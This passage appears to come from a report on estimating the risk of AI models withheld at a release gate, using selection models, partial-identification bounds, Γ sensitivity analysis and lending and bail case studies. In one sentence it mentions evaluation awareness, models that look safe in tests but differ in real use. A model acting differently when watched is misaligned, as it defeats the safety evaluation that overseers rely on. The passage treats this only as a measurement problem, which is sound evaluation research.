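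A company that fears losing customers to a rival's launch may rush its testing and safeguards as well as its release decision, so the launch date can violate the exclusion restriction even though the company doesn't choose it. Suppose the company releases 75% of its candidates just before a rival's launch and 50% at other times, and the released models have incident rates of 10% and 5.5% respectively. An analyst who trusts the exclusion restriction will conclude that *ρ* is 0.6 and that the models held back before the launch had a 43% risk. But the same data would also arise if hidden reasons played no part and rushed safety work raised every candidate's risk from 5.5% to 10%. In that case, the models held back before the launch would have a 10% risk.

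A rival's launch can also change the risk after release. If the rival's model offers attackers the same abilities, some will use it instead. Two companies may launch at about the same time because both have adopted a new training method, and that method could directly affect the risk of their models.

A holiday or a review queue at a regulator might delay a release for reasons unrelated to the model. But a model released three weeks late is still released, so the delay matters only if the developer abandons the release in the meantime, perhaps because a newer version is ready. New laws are less useful for a selection model. Developers might hurry models out before New York's RAISE Act takes effect, but the Act's reporting duties could also change how many incidents are recorded.

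Data can't prove an exclusion restriction, but can sometimes provide evidence against it. Fernández-Val and Hong point out in *A Distribution Regression Approach to Censored Selection Models* (2026) that a variable with more than two values provides more equations than are needed to estimate the model. If no single *ρ* fits the incident rates under plentiful, limited and very scarce capacity, something in the model is wrong.

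### Relying on the shape of the curve

Heckman's method will produce an estimate even without an excluded variable, if the chance of release varies with test scores. The harm equation is linear in the scores and the inverse Mills ratio is curved, so the regression can in principle separate their effects. Identification then depends entirely on these assumed shapes.

In practice the curve is nearly straight. Pan and Zhang (2024), in *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions*, explain that when candidates' chances of release don't vary much, the ratio is close to linear and almost indistinguishable from the features themselves. Between a 25% and a 75% chance of release, a straight line in *γz* accounts for more than 99% of the ratio's variation. The estimate of *σ* depends on the remaining less than 1%, so a few unusual incidents or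 a slight bend in the true relationship between scores and harm could change its sign.

The assumption that the errors follow a bell curve is also a guess. Pan and Zhang note that estimates can be clearly biased if the errors follow some other distribution. Without the assumption, the coefficients in Heckman's linear model are undetermined unless the analyst has an excluded variable or adds another restriction. For AI models, the far end of the curve matters most because it contains the candidates that worried reviewers the most, and none of those has field data.

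### Doing without an excluded variable

Kim and Lee, and separately Pan and Zhang, show that an analyst can do without both the bell-curve assumption and the excluded variable if release depends on a model's features in a complicated enough way. Their main assumption is that hidden selection has the same effect on all candidates that are equally likely to be released.

Suppose one group of candidate models has strong hacking ability and excellent safeguards, while another has weaker hacking ability and weaker safeguards. Models in both groups have a 75% chance of release. Hidden selection then lowers the average observed harm in both groups by the same amount, so it cancels out when the analyst subtracts one average from the other. The remaining difference is the effect of the groups' different hacking ability and safeguards.

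One such comparison gives one equation with two unknown effects. If it always takes the same number of safeguard points to offset an extra point of hacking ability in the release decision, further comparisons only repeat that equation. If that number varies, for instance because reviewers demand much stronger safeguards once a model can hack well, a second comparison gives a new equation, and the analyst can solve for both effects.

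These results require harm to be a linear function of the features, though the analyst can include squares and combinations of them. The curvature in the gate must not also appear in the harm equation. Kim and Lee's version requires the chance of release to keep changing with at least one continuous feature, which rules out a strict pass mark with a 0% chance below it and a 100% chance above. The analyst also has to estimate the chance of release without assuming its shape, and forty candidates would be far too few for that.

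A more serious problem for a regulator is that Kim and Lee's method can't separate the intercept *α*, which determines the overall level of harm, from the selection bias, so they set *α* to zero. The method could therefore show how much more harmful a model becomes as its hacking ability grows, but not whether the held-back models' risk is 10% or 43%.

Other new methods use more detailed data. Fernández-Val and Hong replace the yes-or-no decision with a graded one, such as the number of hours someone works. For AI, the equivalent would be how many customers a developer allows to use a model. This reveals more about how selection works at different levels of access, but their method still needs an excluded variable. They describe a 2025 paper by Chen, Liu and Zhang that lets the variable affect the outcome too, but requires it to leave the hidden correlation unchanged at every level of selection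 instead of just one. A rival's launch that made testing less careful would probably violate that condition.

*Poisson Regression under Multivariate Sample Selection* (2026) covers counts, such as the number of incidents per model, and proves that its outcome equation can be estimated without an excluded variable. It assumes jointly normal errors, so it has the same weakness as Heckman's method without an excluded variable.

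### What happened when lenders tried it

Banks have tested these corrections in predicting whether rejected loan applicants would have repaid, a problem they call reject inference. The most useful studies are the few in which a lender accepted people it would normally have refused, so researchers could compare the corrected predictions with those people's repayment records.

*Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) uses data from a lender that occasionally accepted almost everyone. Banasik and Crook built an artificial acceptance rule from 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to rank 9,668 English and Welsh applicants, whom they divided into five bands. In the top band 89% repaid, compared with 45% in the bottom band. They then treated only the top band as accepted and tried to predict repayment for everyone.

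A standard model built on the top band classified 70.2% of all applicants correctly, and one built on all five bands classified 73.7% correctly, so a perfect correction could have gained about 3.5 percentage points. The bivariate probit classified 69.8% correctly, no better than the 70.1% for an ordinary probit, and its estimated correlations were all between −0.10 and −0.01, none statistically significant. Knowing only what proportion of all applicants would repay, and setting the cut-off to match, would have gained 2.4 points, so for this lender the overall level of risk mattered more than a better model of individual applicants.

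The team's earlier paper, *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models*, found a small improvement from the same method and suggested that it could help when loan officers overrule a scoring rule. Banasik and Crook add that the correction is useful only if the officers acted on information that affects repayment and is missing from the new model.

Kozodoi and colleagues found worse results when they checked predictions against randomly approved loans. They measured the share of loans that would go bad if a lender used each method to choose the safest 20–40% of applicants. Ignoring rejected applicants led to a bad-loan rate of 23.9%, and the bivariate probit raised it to 30.2%. A two-step Heckman model that used machine learning to predict the outcome had a rate of 23.8%, about the same as making no correction. They suspect that hidden reasons had little influence in this data because the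 lender had automated its decisions.

In a simulation, researchers hid one feature from the scorecard and let staff use that feature to overrule it. The Heckman model beat the researchers' own method once staff had changed more than 20% of decisions. But when decisions followed the scorecard closely, the Heckman model gave extremely poor predictions, so applying it as a precaution can do harm.

Chen and Astebro (2017) reached a similar conclusion, writing that empirical research on Heckman's model for lending "shows little promise". A presentation by Feelders lists three studies in which the correlation had the opposite sign from the one expected. This could mean that lenders' hidden reasons led them to accept the worse risks, but a misspecified model could produce the same result.

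The correction may suit AI gates better than automated lending, because people have more influence over the decisions. In the earlier version of the forty-candidate example without a fixed pass mark, developers released 10 of 16 models with poor scores and held back 4 of 24 with good ones. A rule that released all the models with good scores and no others would have decided differently in 14 of the 40 cases, or 35%. That is above the level at which the Heckman model did best in the lending simulation. But the lending studies had thousands of borrowers and many defaults, while the example has 30 released models and 3 incidents. The studies also mostly measured how well a method ranked or classified individuals, so they are only indirect evidence of how well it estimates the average risk of a rejected group.

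### A test the reviewers never saw

A shadow variable reverses the exclusion restriction. It predicts the outcome but has no effect on the release decision once the analyst accounts for the outcome and the logged features. For AI models, it could be a test that researchers invent after the release decisions and run on every stored candidate.

Suppose the new test flags 80% of the released models that caused incidents and 20% of those that did not, and that these rates also apply to held-back models. If it flags half of the held-back models, the share *h* that would have caused an incident satisfies

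0.8*h* + 0.2(1 − *h*) = 0.5

so *h* is 50%. The test must be a good predictor for this to work. If it flagged 25% of harmful models and 20% of harmless ones, a change of one percentage point in the share of held-back models flagged would move the estimate of *h* by 20 points.

Bücker (2026) shows in *The price of a weak shadow variable* how easily this kind of analysis can go wrong. He re-examined a study he had co-written about a German bank, which had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications. Of those borrowers, 169 defaulted. The original study used the number of months an applicant had lived at their current address as the shadow variable, because it seemed to have no effect on acceptance. But it also barely predicted default, scoring 0.33 on a measure where Bücker wanted at least 10. Under the study's own estimates, the weighted data contained only as much information as 154 equally weighted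 applications.

None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics would have worked, because the only one that predicted default well enough, the credit bureau score, also strongly affected acceptance. Bücker found the same problem in 1.8 million applications to the American lender Lending Club, and argues that it is to be expected because a lender that wants to avoid defaults will use any characteristic that predicts them.

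A careful AI developer will likewise use every good safety test it has, so the shadow variable would have to be a test that didn't exist when the reviewers made their decisions. Even a new test could fail as a shadow variable if it detects the same evasive answers that worried a reviewer. It may then flag held-back models more often than equally dangerous released ones, which would make the estimated risk too high.

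## Bounds on the risk of held-back models

Selection models and shadow variables produce a single estimate of the risk of held-back models, but only if the analyst accepts an assumption that the data can't confirm. The alternative is to report the full range of risks that fit the data, then add assumptions one at a time and show how far each narrows that range. Economists call this partial identification.

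In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) reviews the approach, which he began developing in 1989. He thinks researchers too often choose assumptions because they lead to one exact answer. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger.

One of his first examples, which Molinari (2020) retells in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, was about homelessness. Researchers interviewed a sample of homeless people and wanted to know how many had a home six months later, but could find only some of them by then. The missing people are like held-back models, because the researchers knew how many there were but not what happened to them.

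### The worst-case range

With a release log, the only unknown in the equation for overall risk is P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = 0), the risk among held-back models. As a probability, it must lie between 0 and 1. Substituting those two extremes gives

P(*S* = 1) × P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = 1) ≤ P(*Y* = 1) ≤ P(*S* = 1) × P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = 1) + P(*S* = 0)

In the forty-candidate example, if none of the 10 held-back models would have caused an incident, the total is 3 in 40, which gives the lower limit of 7.5% (0.75 × 10%). If all 10 would have, the total is 13 in 40, which gives the upper limit of 32.5% (7.5% + 25%).

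The width of the range is always P(*S* = 0), the share of candidates that developers held back. More data of the same kind won't narrow the range. For the held-back models alone, the range runs from 0% to 100%, because without assumptions the data don't rule out any level of risk.

The range also depends on what counts as a candidate. If the developers in the example had counted another 90 exploratory versions as held-back candidates, the range would run from 3 in 130 to 103 in 130, or 2% to 79%. An outsider with truncated data can't calculate the range.

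At the other extreme, assuming that held-back models carry the same risk as released ones gives a single figure of 10%. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. Most of the useful work relies on assumptions between the two extremes.

### Are held-back models at least as risky?

The mildest assumption that many people would accept is that the gate does not select backwards:

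P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = 0) ≥ P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = 1)

Under this assumption, held-back models have a risk of at least 10%, which narrows the overall range from 7.5–32.5% to 10–32.5% but leaves the upper limit unchanged. A developer therefore can't claim that its held-back models were harmless, but the assumption doesn't help anyone show that the risk is acceptably low.

The main argument that held-back models are riskier than released ones is that developers test for danger and hold back models that alarm them. Lending provides some support. When a German lender approved applicants without scoring them, those it would usually have rejected would probably have defaulted at about three times the normal rate.

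The assumption concerns the average risk of held-back models, so it can hold even if developers hold back many models for commercial reasons and these are quite safe. Suppose developers held back 6 of the ten for commercial reasons, with a risk of 5%, and 4 for safety reasons. The average risk is still at least 10% if the risk of those 4 is at least 17.5%.

If the log honestly records why each model was held back, the analyst can apply the assumption only where it is plausible. Assuming a risk of at least 10% for the 4 models held back for safety, and nothing about the other 6, gives a lower limit of (3 + 0.4)/40, or 8.5%.

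A more serious objection is that the gate may pass models that only appear safe. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) writes a model's risk in use as *p*ℓ₁ + (1 − *p*)ℓ₀, where *p* is how often some hidden feature is present in real use, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the average losses with and without it. If the feature never occurs in tests, testers measure only ℓ₀, however large ℓ₁ is. Evaluation awareness can have this effect, and if it is common enough, the released models could be riskier than the held-back ones.

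The assumption is probably right for most gates and harms, but an analyst should state it separately for each kind of harm because the direction of the bias can differ.

### Limiting the difference with Γ

To lower the upper limit, the analyst has to assume that held-back models are not too much worse than released ones. The sensitivity parameter Γ expresses this assumption in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9.

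Γ is the largest factor by which the odds of an incident may differ, in either direction, between held-back and released models with the same recorded features. If *p* is the risk among released models, the risk among held-back ones must lie between

*p* / (*p* + Γ(1 − *p*)) and Γ*p* / (1 − *p* + Γ*p*)

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses this form. With *p* at 10% and Γ at 3, the risk for held-back models is between 0.1 / (0.1 + 2.7), or 3.6%, and 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 25%. Held-back models are a quarter of all candidates, so they add between 0.9 and 6.25 percentage points to the 7.5% from released models, for an overall risk between 8.4% and 13.75%.

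| Assumption | Risk among held-back models | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 7.5–32.5% |
| At least as risky as released models | 10–100% | 10–32.5% |
| Γ = 10 | 1.1–52.6% | 7.8–20.7% |
| Γ = 3 | 3.6–25% | 8.4–13.75% |
| Γ = 3 and at least as risky | 10–25% | 10–13.75% |
| Same risk (Γ = 1) | 10% | 10% |

The example assumes that the true risk is 50% among held-back models and 20% overall. Those figures correspond to a Γ of 9, so the range for Γ = 3 is too narrow to include them and is as wrong as a single bad estimate would be.

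When test scores are recorded, a smaller Γ can be enough to account for the difference in risk between released and held-back models. In the earlier version of the example without a fixed pass mark, the risk among released models was 5% for good scores and 20% for poor ones, and developers held back 4 models with good scores and 6 with poor ones. Applying Γ = 3 to each group gives between 0.5 and 3.1 expected incidents among the ten, and an overall risk of 8.8% to 15.3%. To reach 5 incidents, Γ must be about 7.3 instead of 9, because the scores already account for part of the difference.

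Some researchers limit the ratio of the two risks instead of the ratio of their odds. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) does this for loans and bail. The "at least as risky" assumption is the same method with the lower limit on the ratio set to 1. Risk ratios are easier to explain than odds ratios, but they can produce risks above 100%. Tripling a 40% risk gives 120%, whereas tripling its odds gives a risk of 67%.

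Rambachan and colleagues also show how to use a proxy outcome, meaning a related event that is observed for everyone. Suppose the log records which models caused a serious incident during internal use, and for 85% of released models this matches whether they caused a public incident. If the match is equally good for held-back models, and 1 of the 10 caused an internal incident, their risk lies between 15% − 10% and 15% + 10%, or 5% and 25%. The match may not be equally good, because a developer may watch a worrying model more closely than an ordinary one.

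### Defending a choice of Γ

The field data can't supply Γ, because it describes the outcomes that are missing. An analyst has to defend it with other evidence.

One way to choose Γ is to ask experts for a range of probabilities and convert it to odds ratios. Mansouri gives the example of a 10% risk among observed cases and a hidden risk that experts put between 5% and 20%. The odds at 20% are 2.25 times the odds at 10%, which are 2.1 times the odds at 5%, so the smallest Γ that covers the range is 2.25. Asking for probabilities seems sensible, since few people have useful intuitions about odds ratios.

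Evidence from another field can also suggest a rough value for Γ. The ratio estimated from the German loans was 3.2. If held-back AI models were also 3.2 times as risky as released ones, their risk in the example would be 32% and Γ would have to be at least 4.2.

A third method compares the hidden factors with recorded ones. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, a 2018 paper on choosing treatments from past records, suggests asking whether an unrecorded factor could plausibly matter as much as a recorded one. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for a study in which a heart procedure appeared to reduce 30-day survival. The researchers left out each recorded patient characteristic in turn and calculated the corresponding Γ. Most of these values were larger than the Γ at which the apparent harm could disappear,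 so the researchers did not consider the finding robust.

The same exercise would mislead an analyst in the forty-candidate example, because reviewers' private worries can matter much more than anything in the log. Using the test scores raised the estimated risk of held-back models from 10% to 14%, multiplying the odds by about 1.5. An analyst who assumed that hidden reasons mattered no more than the scores would set Γ at 1.5, far below the 7.3 needed for the bounds to include the true risk.

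A developer could also manipulate the result through the choice of benchmark. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) warns that researchers could choose a comparison that makes the Γ needed to overturn their finding look large. A developer could do this by comparing hidden reasons with a trivial recorded feature, such as the day of the week testing began. Regulators should therefore ask for the comparison with the strongest recorded feature, and preferably fix the method before seeing the results.

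Much of this literature uses Γ to limit how much hidden factors can affect the odds of selection, which here would be the odds of release. We can't simply apply values of Γ from that work to the odds of harm. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit outcomes directly because it is hard to reason about how hidden factors influenced the past decisions of judges or doctors.

### Finding where the conclusion changes

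The analyst can report the Γ at which the conclusion changes instead of defending one value. Suppose a regulator will accept an overall risk of up to 15%. The upper limit reaches 15% when the risk among held-back models is 30%, since 7.5% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%. The odds at 30% are 3 to 7, about 3.9 times the odds at 10%. The conclusion that the risk is acceptable therefore holds for any Γ up to about 3.9.

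This lets people with different views discuss whether the odds of an incident could be four times as high for held-back models as for released ones. Someone who has attended the release meetings may be able to answer that question better than a question about the value of Γ.

Rambachan and colleagues used the same idea on loan applications to a large Australian bank. When they ignored hidden factors, a credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated how strong those factors would have to be for the difference to disappear.

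A breakdown value is the amount of bias from hidden factors that would change a conclusion. It does not measure how much bias there is, so a high value does not show that hidden factors are weak. *A Pilot Design for Observational Studies* (2019) makes this distinction for medical studies.

### Adding sampling error

The ranges so far treat the 10% incident rate among released models as exact. That is reasonable if a regulator wants to know only about these forty candidates, because the 3 incidents were observed and the worst-case range of 3 to 13 incidents needs no further allowance for chance. If the regulator wants to know what the same developers and gate would produce over many candidates, 10% is only an estimate, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 27%.

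A simple way to combine the two is to put each end of that interval into the formula. With Γ = 3 and a release rate of 75%, the lower end gives an overall risk of 1.8% and the upper end gives 33%. The range without sampling error was 8.4% to 13.75%, so sampling error accounts for most of the combined width. With thirty released models and a modest Γ, the small sample is a bigger problem than the missing outcomes, although Manski writes that the reverse is often true.

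The worst-case range can also allow for uncertainty about the release rate. The lower limit is the share of candidates that were released and caused an incident, 3 in 40. The upper limit, 13 in 40, counts every candidate except the 27 that were released without causing an incident. Both limits are ordinary proportions, so each has a 95% interval. Taking the lower end of the first interval and the upper end of the second gives a range of 1.6% to 49%.

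This interval is slightly wider than necessary. According to *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020), the usual aim is an interval that contains the true value with the chosen probability, wherever in the range that value lies. If the range is wide, the true risk can't be close to both ends, so only an error at the nearer end could exclude it. The analyst can therefore allow a 5% chance of error at each end instead of 2.5%, which gives 2.1% to 47%.

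*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) used this procedure to study other ways of matching reviewers to papers. The researchers replaced the missing scores, such as reviewers' ratings of their own expertise, first with the lowest possible value and then with the highest, and added a margin for sampling error.

With ten times as many candidates in the same proportions, the combined worst-case range would shrink from 2–47% to about 5–37%. Even with unlimited candidates, it would be no narrower than 7.5–32.5%. Mansouri found the same pattern in simulations with Γ fixed at 2. As the number of cases grew from 1,000 to 100,000, the average width of the combined range fell from 0.614 to 0.147, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the part due to missing outcomes stayed at 0.095.

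An analyst should report both ranges. If most of the width comes from chance, data on more released models would reduce it. If most of it comes from missing outcomes, the regulator needs outcomes for some of the held-back models or stronger assumptions.

### Severe harms

An incident rate counts a million-dollar incident and a billion-dollar one equally. Average damage accounts for the size of each incident, but its worst case has no upper limit, because a single held-back model could have caused damage with no obvious maximum.

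Molinari shows that data can put an upper limit on a percentile even when damage is unlimited, if a large enough share of cases is observed. In the forty-candidate example, 27 candidates are known to have caused no serious incident, so the median damage from serious incidents is zero whatever the held-back models would have done. But the ten held-back models could be the worst 25% of candidates, so the data put no upper limit on damage above the 75th percentile, where the disasters would be.

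Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst part of the distribution. For the worst 10% of forty candidates, it is the average loss from the worst four. If *L* is the loss and β is the share of cases in the tail, then

CVaR = the minimum over η of { η + E[max(*L* − η, 0)] / β }

E means the average over all cases. The minimum occurs when η is the loss at the edge of the tail, and the second term then adds the average excess beyond that loss.

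For a simple yes-or-no outcome with probability *r*, CVaR is *r*/β, or 1 if *r* exceeds β. With a 10% tail (β = 0.1), any overall incident rate of 10% or more gives a CVaR of 1. CVaR is therefore more informative than the incident rate only if the analyst has information on how severe incidents would be.

### The "Hidden Tails" bounds

In November 2026, Mansouri published bounds on CVaR for cases where past decisions hide some outcomes. He built them to evaluate predictors, such as a formula that estimates whether a borrower will default. The loss is the size of the prediction error, scaled from 0 to 1.

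Each hidden case has two possible losses, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. The analyst finds the upper limit by giving the larger loss the highest probability that Γ allows, then calculating CVaR over the observed and hidden cases together. Using the lowest allowed probability instead gives the lower limit. Mansouri proves that every value between the two limits is compatible with the data and the chosen Γ, so narrowing the range requires more information or a stronger assumption.

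His opening example shows why we may not be able to tell from past records which of two predictors is better. In round numbers, suppose 50 of 200 cases have known outcomes, and the event happened in 25 of those 50. Predictor A always predicts that the event won't happen, and predictor B always predicts that it will. Each is wrong in 25 of the 50 known cases, so their records are equally good.

If the event happened in none of the 150 hidden cases, A is wrong in 25 of the 200 cases and B in 175. Over the half of the cases where each predictor does worst, A's average error is 25% and B's is 100%. If the event happened in all the hidden cases, these figures are reversed. A limit on Γ reduces the possible difference, but for any Γ above 1 either predictor could still be the better one.

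Tests on loan data suggest that this matters in practice. Mansouri ranked three predictors by their CVaR on LendingClub applications from 2012, first using only accepted borrowers. When he estimated CVaR for all applicants, two of the three pairwise rankings reversed, even with Γ at 1. These estimates rely on extrapolation, because 180,903 of the 390,644 applications had credit scores below 660 and none of those applicants received a loan. A strict pass mark for releasing AI models would likewise leave no outcome data for models that fall below it.

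He also deliberately hid some known repayment outcomes, using a true Γ of 3, and tried to rank the predictors on the rest. For the worst 5% of losses, the bounds with Γ at 3 settled 37 of 60 comparisons, all correctly, and left 23 undecided. With Γ at 1, the method ranked every pair, but across two tail sizes it got 16 of 120 comparisons wrong. Whether avoiding such errors justifies leaving 23 comparisons undecided depends on how harmful a wrong decision would be.

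### Applying the method to a few dozen AI models

A regulator usually cares about the harm a model does, not the error of a formula that predicts it. The same calculation works for harm if the analyst can say in advance how much damage an incident would cause. Suppose that in the version of the example with good and poor scores, an incident would cost $10 million for a model with a good score and $100 million for one with a poor score. With Γ at 3:

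- The average loss per candidate is between $6.4 million and $11.8 million.
- The average loss in the worst 10% is between $64 million and $100 million.

The tail reaches its maximum because up to 11.4% of candidates could cause a $100 million incident, which is enough to fill the worst 10%. In reality, the cost of an incident is uncertain. Mansouri notes that outcomes on a continuous scale would need a different assumption about what is hidden, and that unlimited losses would need further conditions on the tail.

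The small number of models is a bigger obstacle. His general guarantee adds a margin for sampling error that grows as the tail gets smaller and Γ gets larger. For forty candidates, a 10% tail, Γ at 3 and a lowest release rate of 62.5%, one part of that margin exceeds 200, though the largest possible loss is 1. The guarantee then covers the full range from 0 to 1. Reducing that part of the margin to 0.1 would take about 200 million candidates. Simpler methods for a few groups of models can do better, because the formula is deliberately cautious and has to cover many predictors at once. But a 10% tail of forty models still contains only four.

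If a group has no incidents and the analyst sets *p* to zero, the formula for Γ gives a risk of zero for held-back models too, no matter how large Γ is. A developer with 10 released hacking models and no incidents could then claim to have shown that its held-back hacking models were harmless. The analyst should instead use an upper limit for *p*. For 0 incidents in 10, the 95% upper limit is 26%, so a Γ of 3 allows a risk of up to 51% among the held-back models.

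The guarantee also assumes that cases are independent, but revisions of the same model are not. For a few dozen AI models, the most defensible use of the method is to identify which severe outcomes the record doesn't rule out, without assigning them a precise confidence level.

### Deciding with a range

A regulator that wants assurance should accept a risk only if its upper bound is at or below the accepted limit. If the lower bound is above the limit, the risk is too high under every assumption compatible with the evidence. If the limit lies between the bounds, the evidence does not establish whether the risk is within it.

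With a limit of 15% and Γ at 3, the forty candidates pass, because the upper bound is 13.75%. If the regulator is asking about future candidates from the same process, those fail, because the upper bound including sampling error is 33%. With a limit of 5%, the forty candidates fail even if all ten held-back models were harmless, because the 3 known incidents are already 7.5% of the forty.

The usual objection is that such bounds are too wide to act on. Manski recounts that in 1954 the statistician William Cochran and two colleagues proposed a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers, but that by 1977 Cochran thought the resulting errors were too large to be useful.

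The objection is especially strong for AI gates. Under the worst-case bounds, a developer that holds back 25% of its candidates has an upper bound on risk of at least 25%, even if its released models never cause an incident, while a developer that releases everything has no such penalty. A regulator that applied the rule carelessly would discourage developers from holding models back. It should use the rule to decide whether to admit more models, and judge released models by their own record.

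Manski's reply to the general objection is that a wide range accurately describes what the evidence supports. A narrower range would come from an assumption, and the decision would then depend on that assumption even if nobody stated it. Some decisions are also the same across the whole of a wide range. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study algorithms that make decisions about two groups of people. When the data show that an existing algorithm is not one of the best available compromises between accuracy and fairness, they can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were.

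Manski describes two ways to choose when the range doesn't settle a decision. Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall, compared with the best choice in hindsight, is smallest.

Suppose a regulator thinks releasing a held-back model is worthwhile if its risk is below 20%, and Γ = 3 puts that risk between 3.6% and 25%. Maximin favors holding the models back, because releasing them would do more harm than good if the risk were 25%. Minimax regret favors release, because releasing them at a 25% risk does net harm equivalent to 0.05 incidents per model, while holding them back at a 3.6% risk forgoes a net benefit equivalent to 0.16. If the regulator sets no limit on Γ, the risk could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The largest regrets are then 0.8 for releasing and 0.2 for holding back, so both rules favor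 holding the models back.

If the regulator can release some of the group and hold back the rest, it minimizes its maximum regret by releasing about 77% of the models, or 8 in 10. Manski defends this kind of split in medicine as a way to diversify. It is much less attractive for AI models if a single release could cause a catastrophe, because the calculation treats the eight releases as separate risks with modest stakes.

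## Comparing gates of different strictness

Bounds on the risk of held-back models are wide because nobody sees what those models would have done. But a model that one developer holds back might have passed another developer's looser gate. If the two gates assess similar candidates, field data from the looser one include the kind of models that the stricter one rejects.

Economists have used this idea to study bail judges. In New York City, the court schedule largely determines which judge hears a case, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. When a lenient judge releases someone a strict colleague would have jailed, researchers can observe whether that person then misses a court date or is arrested again.

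### Three gates and one mix of candidates

Suppose three developers have candidates with the same mix of risks but use gates of different strictness. The middle gate has the same release and incident rates as the forty-candidate example.

| Gate | Released | Incident rate among released | Released and harmful, as a share of all candidates | Possible risk for all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
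| Strict | 60% | 6% | 3.6% | 3.6–43.6% |
| Middle | 75% | 10% | 7.5% | 7.5–32.5% |
| Lenient | 90% | 15% | 13.5% | 13.5–23.5% |

Each range in the last column is the worst-case range for a single gate. Because the candidates have the same mix of risks, the true overall risk must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 13.5% and 23.5%.

This also narrows the range for models that the middle gate rejects. They are 25% of its candidates, and they must account for the 6 to 16 percentage points between its 7.5% and the overall risk. Their risk is therefore between 24% and 64%, whereas the middle gate's data alone would allow anything from 0% to 100%.

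In this example, the lenient gate's range lies inside the ranges of the other two, so the stricter gates don't narrow it. A stricter gate can narrow it if it releases some models that the lenient gate stops. Suppose a fourth gate releases 75% of the same mix of models, and 20% of those released cause an incident. Then 15% of all candidates are both released and harmful, compared with 13.5% under the lenient gate, so the fourth gate must have released some dangerous models that the lenient gate would have stopped. This raises the lower limit on the share of all candidates that are dangerous to 15%.

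*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2026) proves that the opposite assumption, that all decision-makers rank cases alike, does not narrow these bounds. Under that assumption, nobody releases the cases that the most lenient decision-maker rejects, so the data contain no outcomes for them.

### The models that only a looser gate releases

If two gates rank models alike, every model that passes the stricter gate also passes the looser one. An analyst can then calculate the risk of the models that pass only the looser gate, although the shared ranking doesn't narrow the bounds. The models that pass the middle gate but not the strict one make up 15% of candidates, and harmful models in this group make up 7.5% − 3.6%, or 3.9%, of candidates. The risk for this group is 3.9/15, or 26%. For models that pass only the lenient gate, it is (13.5 − 7.5)/15,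 or 40%.

These marginal risks can be far above the average. Moving from the middle gate to the lenient one raises the incident rate among released models from 10% to only 15%, but the newly admitted models have a risk of 40%.

The calculation gives the wrong answer if the gates rank models differently. Suppose 5% of all candidates would pass the strict gate but fail the middle one, and these have a risk of 2%. Suppose another 20% of all candidates would pass the middle gate but fail the strict one. The release and incident rates in the table could be the same, but the risk of the models that only the middle gate passes would be 20%, not 26%.

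Data can sometimes disprove a shared ranking. If two gates share a ranking, the looser one can't release fewer harmful models than the stricter one, and the share of all models that are both released and harmful can't differ between them by more than their release rates do. The fourth gate above fails this test. Kolesár and colleagues also re-examined 67,060 cases in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, where prosecutors decided whether to drop minor charges. An earlier team had applied a similar test there and rejected a shared ranking in three of the nine courts.

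No gate in the example releases the last 10% of candidates, so their risk has to be extrapolated. The marginal risks of 26% and 40% apply to models around the 67.5% and 82.5% points of the ranking. Extending a straight line through them gives an estimate of about 52% at the 95% point, the middle of the last group. The overall risk is then 13.5% + 10% × 52%, or about 19%.

An analyst could instead draw a line through the incident rates of 6%, 10% and 15%. This line reaches 17.8% at a release rate of 100%. Both lines predict negative risks at release rates below about 40%, so neither can be right over the whole range, though either might be accurate between 90% and 100%.

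| Estimate for all candidates | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| 13.5–23.5% | The same mix of candidates at each gate, and no effect of the gate on harm except through release |
| 17.5–23.5% | Also a shared ranking, with the last 10% at least as risky as the 15% before them |
| About 19% | Also that marginal risk keeps rising in a straight line |
| 17.8% | The first row's assumptions, and that the incident rate among released models keeps rising in a straight line |

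Using the difference between gates to estimate the overall risk would be a mistake. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) gives a formula for doing this, which assumes that the hidden features that make decision-makers disagree more about a case are unrelated to its risk. Chen, Li and Mao consider this assumption too strong for most purposes. In the three-gate example, the formula gives (13.5 − 3.6)/(90 − 60), or 33%, which is above the upper bound of 23.5%. The assumption fails here because the gates disagree mainly about risky models, so 33% is only the average of the two marginal risks.

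### What New York's bail cases showed

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) studied 595,186 cases heard by 268 New York judges between 2008 and 2013. The judges released 73% of defendants. Finding out whether they treated equally risky Black and white defendants differently required knowing the misconduct rate each group would have had if the judges had released everyone.

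They imagined a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly every defendant. The average risk could be measured directly from that judge's cases, because almost no outcomes would be missing. No such judge existed, so they plotted each judge's misconduct rate among released defendants against the judge's release rate and extrapolated to a release rate of 100%. They tried a straight line, a quadratic curve and a local linear fit, the last of which relies mostly on the most lenient judges for its estimate near 100%.

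Kolesár and colleagues later used summary data from the same cases to calculate bounds for each judge and find where they overlap.

| Misconduct rate | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Among those released | 26.9% | 32.9% |
| If all were released: straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% |
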